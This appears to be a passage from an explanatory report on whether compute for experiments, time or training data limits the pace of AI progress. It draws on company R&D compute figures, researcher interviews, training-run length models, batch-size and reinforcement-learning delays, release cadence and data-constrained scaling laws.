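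Sometimes experiments on small models show no trend to extrapolate. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, presumably because models that weak seldom produce answers worth rewarding. Someone who could experiment only on small models could have concluded that the method was useless.

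### Where the R&D compute goes

If experiments matter this much, developers should be spending heavily on them, and they are. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the last column follow from the other two:

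| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

None of these companies published the cost of its final runs. For the Chinese developers, Denain and Wu took estimates of each released model's training compute and converted them into dollars by combining the two formulas from the start:

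cost ($) = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed the peak speed of the H800, an Nvidia chip, of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. But utilisation could plausibly be between 15 and 35 percent, and the price between $1.50 and $3, so the same run might cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of such values to see how uncertain the shares were. They also allowed for the delay between training and release by matching each period's spending to models released about a quarter later.

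The OpenAI figure comes from an older Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports of documents shown to investors. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024 and $5 billion in total. The largest final training run was GPT-4.5's, which used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Mid-range values give a cost of about $390 million. The largest cluster, longest run and highest price give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the main finding for OpenAI doesn't depend on the exact values.

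MiniMax's higher share is less certain. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the company's research spending on video.

Final training runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 40 percent utilisation and its other R&D work 20 percent, the 9.6 percent of spending that went to final runs bought about 17 percent of the operations. On the same assumption, final runs at MiniMax took 22.6 percent of spending but 37 percent of operations, which is still a minority.

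The rest of the money pays for synthetic training data and models that the developer never releases, as well as for testing ideas. If all of OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion had gone to experiments, it would have paid for about 940 tests at 1 percent of the worked run's size, or 94 tests at 10 percent. Even the best-funded developer of 2024 could therefore afford only a limited number of large tests.

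Anthropic has reported that about 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company calls this figure conservative because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable. It also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

These shares reflect how much developers value experiments, but the largest item in a budget may not be what limits progress. Considering what researchers would do with much more labour, the other main input, helps to judge whether it is.

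### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought, a research organisation, put this question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have the same skills as that person but think 30 times as fast, multiplying research labour by 900. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

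Most of the five expected the running time of experiments on limited compute to become the main obstacle. One said it already was, because there was a backlog of experiments waiting to run. They guessed that AI progress overall would go 2 to 20 times faster, with great uncertainty. If progress depends on labour through a constant elasticity, those guesses imply a value between 0.10 and 0.44, so that doubling the research labour would speed up progress by only 7 to 36 percent. (That is an average over an enormous jump. The first doubling would probably do more than the last.)

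The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go if the copies removed every bug, designed better experiments, or ran them at smaller scale wherever possible, and how much whole projects would gain from a better division of staff and chips. A value of 1.3 in this table means 30 percent faster:

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller scale | Better allocation |
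|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | less than no bugs | more than no bugs | about the same as no bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster | little effect |
| 5 | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

The researchers disagreed most about how much waste could be removed. Researcher 3 thought better allocation alone might speed up projects at least tenfold, while researcher 5 expected a 5 percent gain. One interviewee thought companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. Another saw big losses because executives hold up information and teams pursue projects of doubtful value. If a few experiments produce most of the progress, as one interviewee suspected, picking those more often would help as much as having many more chips. But another thought good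 researchers already choose about as well as noisy results allow.

The researchers also differed over whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to take under four months but ten years of progress to take three or four years, which suggests that easy gains would run out. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow, from threefold over the first three years' worth of progress to between fivefold and tenfold over ten years' worth. A new kind of model might explain a growing speed-up. One interviewee expected a discovery as important as the Transformer within three to ten years, and thought that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

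The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, before AI agents could do much research. The answers also concern a company with far more labour than any has today. A researcher can believe that compute would limit a company with 900 times the labour without believing that it limits companies now. Only the remark about the backlog directly concerns today's companies. Attempts to estimate σ, a measure of how well labour replaces compute, from past data instead of intuition have also produced widely varying results.

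The interviewees named some work that needs little compute. One said that fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model to a particular job, depended more on talent than on chips. The same was true of finding better prompts and better software for a model to work with. Small experiments would gain more from abundant labour than large ones, because they mostly require people's time to write the code.

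### Is compute holding research back yet?

AI systems now write much of that code, so more experiments should be waiting for chips. Some testimony suggests that they are. An Anthropic researcher reportedly described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". The quotation comes from interviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but the source used here is Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written article, so it deserves some caution. The researcher also named ideas as a bottleneck, which doesn't fit a strict version of the compute view.

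Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is the best recent evidence against the view, because METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. But outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

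The finding may also depend on Anthropic continuing to get more chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute in proportion. If it can, no bottleneck appears, even though its researchers would slow down without the extra chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Testing ideas is therefore taking more compute, as the compute view predicts. But OpenAI's R&D compute more than doubled in 2025. By this measure, its researchers could run more such tests than the year before. The queue of untested ideas grew only if the number of new ideas rose faster than the number of tests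 they could run.

This disagreement matters for policy. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making companies move compute from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, by a year. The cap would have this effect only if researchers couldn't make up for most of the lost compute. Barnett's study of past innovations led him to doubt how much compute caps could achieve by themselves.

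### Developers with little compute

Some companies already face something like a cap on compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If compute for experiments is the limit, companies like MiniMax and Z.ai should fall far behind unless they can make up the difference in another way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways they might: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could put them ahead, because the other two depend on what a leader has already found and so mainly help them catch up.

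Scarcity can encourage invention. DeepSeek has developed influential methods with modest resources, and a company whose runs are small loses less when a risky idea fails. But most of the big advances, including modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that computing power helps with invention. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rich laboratories also have talented researchers, so the same advances could also support the view that talent is the limit. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

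Copying an advance can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before its details were public. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several rivals followed within months. DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model, R1, with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, although the o1 figure is little more than a guess. Still, a copier needs time for its own training run while the leaders move on, and the leaders can copy the copier's advances too, especially if it publishes its models.

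Copying doesn't seem to remove the need for experiments either. A company that already knows what works should be able to spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, if the Hailuo estimate is about right, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs.

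Training on a rival's outputs, loosely called distillation, probably helps the most. It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason using about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude in what Anthropic called a distillation campaign. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 percent on MATH but only 28.9 percent on the harder AIME problems, where R1 scored 79.8 percent. Results also vary a lot between subjects, and distilled models tend to do worse on questions that require broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one.

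The gap in capability is small. Many developers with little compute release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

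Either figure is much smaller than compute alone would suggest. With training compute growing four to five times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, the same methods and the same rate of growth would need 17 to 20 months to reach the amount that the leaders have today. Open-weight developers are doing about twice as well as that on secret tests and at least four times as well on the index. (The comparison is rough, since the tenfold gap is in total spending and the gap in training compute may be narrower.)

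This doesn't refute the compute view, because followers benefit from experiments that the leaders ran. Knowing that an approach works at large scale saves a follower many failed tests, and training on a leader's outputs gives it part of what the leader gained from its experiments. A better test is whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can take the lead and hold it, and none has. If the leaders start keeping their strongest models to themselves, followers will have no outputs from those models to train on and fewer hints about what works. The lag should then grow if the leaders' experiments were keeping it short.

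## The view that time is the limit

People who think time is the limit argue that much of the work of developing AI has to happen in order, so extra money, chips or staff can shorten it only so far. An experiment takes hours or weeks to give a result, and researchers often need that result before they can plan the next one. A final training run lasts weeks or months, and months or years pass between one generation of models and the next.

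### The best length for a run

A longer training run does more arithmetic on the same chips, but to finish by the same date it has to start earlier, with the chips, budget and methods the developer has then. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out how to balance this tradeoff.

Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date T and starts training L years before it. Its chips, budget and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, but the run keeps whatever it started with. Its effective compute is then proportional to

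L · e^(g(T − L)) = e^(gT) · L · e^(−gL)

The date fixes e^(gT), so the developer needs to maximise L·e^(−gL). The derivative is (1 − gL)·e^(−gL), which is zero when

L = 1/g

Suppose a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year and software progress is threefold a year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so g = ln 12 ≈ 2.48 and the best run lasts 0.40 years, or about 4.8 months. Faster progress makes long runs less worthwhile. If software progress is tenfold a year instead, g = ln 40 ≈ 3.69 and the best length falls to about 3.3 months.

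A run slightly shorter or longer than the best length loses almost no effective compute. At g = ln 12, a 100-day run gets 94 percent of the effective compute of the best run, and a run twice the best length still gets 74 percent.

Sevilla and colleagues got longer times because they used slower growth rates. Counting only the improvement in chips, they found that the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. When they also counted larger budgets and better software, it fell to 6.5 months. They thought these figures were probably too high, partly because long runs break down. When Meta trained its OPT model, its engineers couldn't keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two at a time.

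Developers may not plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme, drew on correspondence with people around EleutherAI, an open research group, who rarely thought about delaying a run to get better hardware. The post concluded that the model was flawed but that its upper bounds were plausible. Sevilla and colleagues' answer to this objection is that a laboratory that gets the length of a run badly wrong will lose to one that happens to get it right.

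The formula also assumes that developers own their chips. A company that could rent any number of chips for a week would do best to wait until just before the deadline to rent them. The leading developers mostly rent, but largely on multi-year contracts, so in this respect they are more like owners.

### What a run can absorb after it starts

The formula's least realistic assumption is that a run can't benefit from anything that improves after it begins. Engineers can save a half-trained model and resume training it on a larger cluster, so an expected increase in the budget is no reason to delay a run. They can add the new chips partway through.

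In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added to their article a case in which chips can be added during a training run but the training method stays fixed. With their original growth rates, the best length for a run rises from 6.5 to 10.2 months. Their equation for this case gives about 6.6 months if, each year, computing power grows fourfold, chips become 30 percent more cost-effective and software progress is threefold. With tenfold software progress, it gives 3.9 months.

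Methods aren't entirely fixed either, because a developer can apply new post-training to an old base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates very roughly that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. A developer that had just finished pre-training could use these techniques without starting again. If a developer could add every improvement to a run as soon as it appeared, waiting would have no advantage and there would be no best length for a run. The developer would keep training and release a copy from time to time.

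### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI has collected the lengths of well-known runs, including these:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
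| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

Training runs became six times longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which contributed a large part of the growth in compute. Compute then grew about 17-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 3 without training runs getting any longer.

Training time rose more steadily in a broader sample. Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released after 2020. Epoch put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expected developers to reach that length around 2027, though the date could fall anywhere between 2025 and 2029. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster. Judging by the table, xAI, which made Grok 3, appears to have been adding them faster already.

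Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models have trained for over 100 days, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training time of several of their largest models. A long run can simply mean that the developer had few chips. LG's EXAONE 4.0 trained for 133 days, one of the longest known runs of 2025, but used less than 1 percent of Grok 3's compute.

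### Trading days for chips

A developer that wants a model sooner can use more chips for fewer days, up to a point. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens and use the results to update the model's parameters. The next step needs the updated parameters, so steps can't run at the same time. More chips help by processing a larger batch in each step, which reduces the number of steps needed.

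Larger batches bring diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this approximation from earlier work, where b is the batch size:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + b_crit/b)

At the critical batch size, b_crit, a training step makes half as much progress as it would with an infinitely large batch. Doubling the batch from there cuts the number of steps by 25 percent but raises compute by 50 percent. At ten times b_crit, the run needs 45 percent fewer steps than at b_crit but 5.5 times the compute.

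The critical batch size seems to grow with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For the worked run of 34 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 52 million tokens and 650,000 steps, or one step every 13 seconds over 100 days. But that study applied the rule only up to 152 billion tokens. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical size directly during the training of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. If it stays level in longer runs, the rule gives too large a batch for the worked run. The same study also trained the smaller model with a batch that grew during the run, which took 43 percent fewer steps than the original run and gave a slightly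 lower loss.

Moving data between chips sets another limit. When engineers split a training step among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and spends more time waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, for a three-month run on 2024 hardware, utilisation would start to fall at about 10^28 FLOP and the run would be impossible above about 10^31 FLOP. The upper limit exists because even tiny calculations and messages take some minimum time.

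That minimum is about 9 microseconds for each multiplication of matrices, the tables of numbers that make up a layer. A network of typical depth needs about 400 of these multiplications in sequence at each training step, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume batches of 4 million tokens, so the example run would take 8.5 million steps and last at least eight and a half hours, even with unlimited chips.

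The limit on efficient training is much tighter, but the worked run is still well within it. In their simplified formula, the largest run that can maintain its utilisation grows with the square of its duration. The worked run is about 29 times smaller than 10^28 FLOP, so it could finish in a little under a fifth of three months, or about 17 days, but it would need about 600,000 chips instead of 100,000. These figures are rough because the formula could be off by a factor of ten or more in compute. At present, a developer is more likely to lack the chips for a quick run than to be unable to use them efficiently.

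This could change soon, because at four to five times a year, training compute would grow from Grok 3's level to 10^28 FLOP during 2027. Whether it does depends heavily on batch size, since the efficient limit grows with the square of the batch size. With the batch size that the fitted rule implies for a run that large, the limit would be several hundred times higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph likewise found that optimistic assumptions could raise it about a thousandfold. But they assumed 20 tokens per parameter, and today's much higher ratios would lower the limit because they require more steps and leave less work in each step to divide among chips.

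### Long tasks in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model can be updated only after an attempt at a task has been scored. The steps of an attempt have to happen in order, since each token depends on those before it and the model often has to wait for a test or a command to finish. Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once but do little to speed up any one attempt.

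Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an attempt at a task on the edge of a model's abilities could take over a million tokens of output. At 100 tokens per second, the model would work for 2.8 hours before getting a score. If each update had to wait for one such attempt, a thousand updates in a row would take 116 days. *KLong* (2026) describes tasks that take over 12 hours, allowing only 200 updates in 100 days, and calls ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks infeasible.

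The slowest attempts hold up the rest, because a common method scores each attempt against others at the same task and has to wait for the whole group to finish. In one group of eight that *Pacemaker* (2026) reports, seven attempts finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470. Across 64 groups, waiting for the slowest quarter took up 37 percent of the time. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest attempt at coding tasks took over four times as long as the median one. According to *WAR* (2026), adding chips isn't enough, because many of them sit idle near the end of each round.

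Better scheduling can keep idle chips busy, but a model still can't learn from the outcome of a 12-hour attempt until the attempt ends. *KLong* therefore starts with short time limits and raises them as training goes on. *Avalon-M1* (2026) does the same and also trains teams of agents to divide up a task. These teams finish long tasks sooner than a single agent does.

If tasks keep getting longer, progress should slow. Goedecke addresses this puzzle in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had offered a prize for solving it. Part of the answer may be that models learn a lot from short or unfinished attempts. *KLong* and *Avalon-M1* both rely on this. No one outside the leading companies knows how much of their reinforcement learning uses hours-long tasks.

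### The time between releases

AI developers are releasing major models much more often. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) ("A new flagship every six days on average"), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Anthropic's average fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half, up to late September. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts flagship models from seven developers and finds that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and about eight in the first half of 2026, when there were 23 releases.

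These gaps are far shorter than a three-month run, so developers must be overlapping runs or releasing several models from the same pre-training. The counts also include cheaper versions. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days later.

Whole generations still take longer. About 33 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, 29 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 13 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Version numbers are partly marketing, though, and small updates can matter too. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, incremental improvements, but says they made coding agents reliable enough for daily use.

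GPT-5 is the best example of a shortage of time shaping a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though the company's spending on R&D compute was set to nearly double to about $9 billion in 2025. Rivals were gaining on OpenAI, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. A larger pre-training run followed by the new kind of post-training would have taken too long, so OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. But Epoch AI also says OpenAI lacked the experimental compute and data to take post-training further, so time wasn't the only constraint.

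### Waiting for experiments

Even a company with unlimited research labour would have to wait for its experiments. Suppose a research cycle consists of five days of people's work and ten days of running the experiment. If the work took no time at all, the cycle would still last ten days, and research would go only 1.5 times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the cycle and the rest becomes s times faster, then

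speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The AI copies in Forethought's interviews think 30 times as fast as people, and interviewees guessed that they would bring a 2- to 20-fold speed-up. If the copies cut the time for people's work to a thirtieth and waiting were the only obstacle, a 2-fold speed-up would mean that waiting takes up 48 percent of the cycle, and a 20-fold speed-up would mean 2 percent.

Much of this waiting comes from a shortage of compute. A test at 1 percent of the worked run's size takes 100 days on 1,000 chips, ten days on 10,000 and one day on 100,000. A company with more chips can also avoid some waiting by testing several possibilities at once. Say a team has to make five yes-or-no choices, each depending on the last. Comparing two versions at a time takes ten runs over five rounds, or 50 days if each round lasts ten days. Testing all 32 combinations at once takes ten days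 but uses more than three times the compute.

More labour can also shorten the wait. AI researchers could watch every experiment constantly and stop it as soon as the result was clear. So the claim that waiting would slow even unlimited labour is right, but it doesn't establish a fixed speed limit.

Waiting has also not prevented research from speeding up so far. Lorica reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If progress depends on the number of research cycles, a doubling means either waiting took up less than half of the old cycle or experiments have become shorter too.

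The case for time as the limit is strongest where experiments have to happen in the physical world. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics, protein research and the control of fusion reactors all need real measurements, which would arrive very slowly compared with the thinking of AI researchers. Faster chips don't speed up a robot's arm or a protein's growth. The interviewee thought abundant research labour might be best used to build laboratories that produce physical results faster.

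## The view that data is the limit

Experiments in the physical world produce data slowly. Text used to be quick to collect, because developers could copy trillions of words from the web at almost no cost, but that supply may be running out. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, believes that "peak data" has arrived, and Elon Musk has claimed that AI training has exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports both remarks and disputes them. If Sutskever and Musk are right, extra chips and money will bring smaller and smaller gains, because larger models will have no new text to train on.

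### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text there is, and revised their figures in June 2024. They started from Google's index, which they put at 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each value, gives 510 trillion. They made similar estimates for other sources, converting pictures and video into an equivalent number of text tokens:

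| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and private messages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate from filtering experiments that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of the indexed web without making their models worse, because much of it is junk. Developers can also train on good text more than once, which the researchers estimate has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, puts the supply after both adjustments at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

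The training sets of large language models had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The worked run leads to a similar date. It uses as much compute as Grok 3, from February 2025, and needs 34 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year and the ratio stays the same, the number of tokens needed roughly doubles each year and reaches 300 trillion after about three years, in early 2028. At 210 tokens per parameter, the run needs 110 trillion tokens, which is about all the good text on the indexed web read once, and the number needed reaches 300 trillion by mid-2026.

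New writing doesn't help much. Web text grows by about 3 percent a year, according to earlier work cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), while the compute used for pre-training has been growing fourfold a year. AI has also written over half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to a study by the firm Graphite cited by Stanford HAI. Closed platforms and private messages hold far more text, but Villalobos and colleagues think that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate people's privacy, and rival companies own different parts of the text.

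Published training sets have grown more slowly than forecast. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion in 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought the figure to over 80 trillion. The slower growth could mean that good text is already scarce, that developers prefer to use their compute for post-training, or that the companies with the largest training sets don't disclose them.

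### Work that nobody recorded

More text of the same kind wouldn't teach a model everything. A 2026 article by Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning the range of skills it demonstrates. The web contains plenty of finished financial spreadsheets, for instance, but few step-by-step records of how an analyst built one. It also contains an enormous amount of code but much less about how a good researcher decides which experiment to run next.

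People learn skilled work from colleagues and a modest amount of practice. Current models need far more examples, and have read 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person reads in a lifetime. Skills they gain from reinforcement learning on one kind of task also seem to carry over only weakly to others. If that doesn't change, developers will have to collect or construct data separately for each kind of skilled work, and there is no existing archive to copy.

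### What a shortage does to a scaling law

The number of training tokens, D, is a variable in the Chinchilla law, so the effect of a shortage can be calculated directly. With the corrected constants, the worked run ends 0.050 above the lowest possible loss. Of this, 0.027 comes from the model's limited size and 0.023 from its limited data. If the developer can't get more than 34 trillion tokens, it can use extra compute only to train a larger model, which reduces the first amount but not the second:

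| Compute, relative to the worked run | Gap if data grows with the model | Gap if data stays at 34 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

According to the law, a shortage of data hardly matters at first and becomes serious only gradually. With fixed data, a hundredfold increase in compute helps as much as a 23-fold increase would if the data grew too.

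This is probably too optimistic. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens of distinct text. The Chinchilla law implies that cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, the loss rose more for larger models. A developer that responds to a shortage of text by building larger models will therefore gain less than the table suggests.

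Quality has no variable of its own in the standard law. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds one, Q, which equals 1 for the cleanest text and is lower for worse text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

Q is fixed for a given dataset, so it only changes the constant B into B/Q^γ. When researchers leave Q out, better data therefore looks like a change in the law's constants. The benefit can still be converted into tokens. With β at 0.366, cleaning that lowers the constant by 10 percent has the same effect as adding 33 percent more text, and cleaning that halves the constant has the same effect as having more than six times as much.

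The constants vary a lot between projects. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, applied constants fitted to the Chinchilla team's experiments to another group's runs on the same web collection. Those constants explained 71 percent of the variation in loss, while constants fitted to the second group's own runs explained 99 percent. Text preparation was one of several differences between the projects, so the gap can't be attributed to text quality alone.

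### Reading the same text again

The obvious remedy for a shortage is to go over the text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues studied this in 2023, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sums up what they found. Up to about four passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. Worthwhile gains continued until about 16 passes and ended at around 40. Their formula for the value of repeated text, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first, is

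effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and further passes can never raise the total above 16 times.

Under this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice a model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its predictions on other text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this, and left most of the runs in which it happened out of their fit. Lovelace and colleagues included such runs. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the loss:

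penalty = P × R × N/U

Here P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. Under this formula, repetition does more harm when the model is large and there is little text. The more detailed version fits better and implies that each extra pass does more damage than the last.

They then tested their law against two older ones by using each to choose a model and training it. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law led to a model of 700 million parameters, trained on the text ten times. Its perplexity was 20.4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 20.4 equally likely tokens. The formula from 2023 led to 950 million parameters, seven passes and a perplexity of 19.3. Their own law led to 2.2 billion parameters, three passes and a perplexity of 17.7. So when text is scarce, it seems better to build a larger model than to repeat the text more times.

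### Buying data efficiency with compute

Developers can also make memorising harder, commonly through weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero throughout training. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, increasing weight decay to ten times its usual setting reduced the penalty constant by about 70 percent. The same increase made models trained on the text only once slightly worse, so it is worthwhile only when text is scarce.

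Kim and colleagues asked how far such methods could go if a developer had unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. With the standard approach, larger models and more passes eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss was 3.75. When they raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They also tried ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models increased. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

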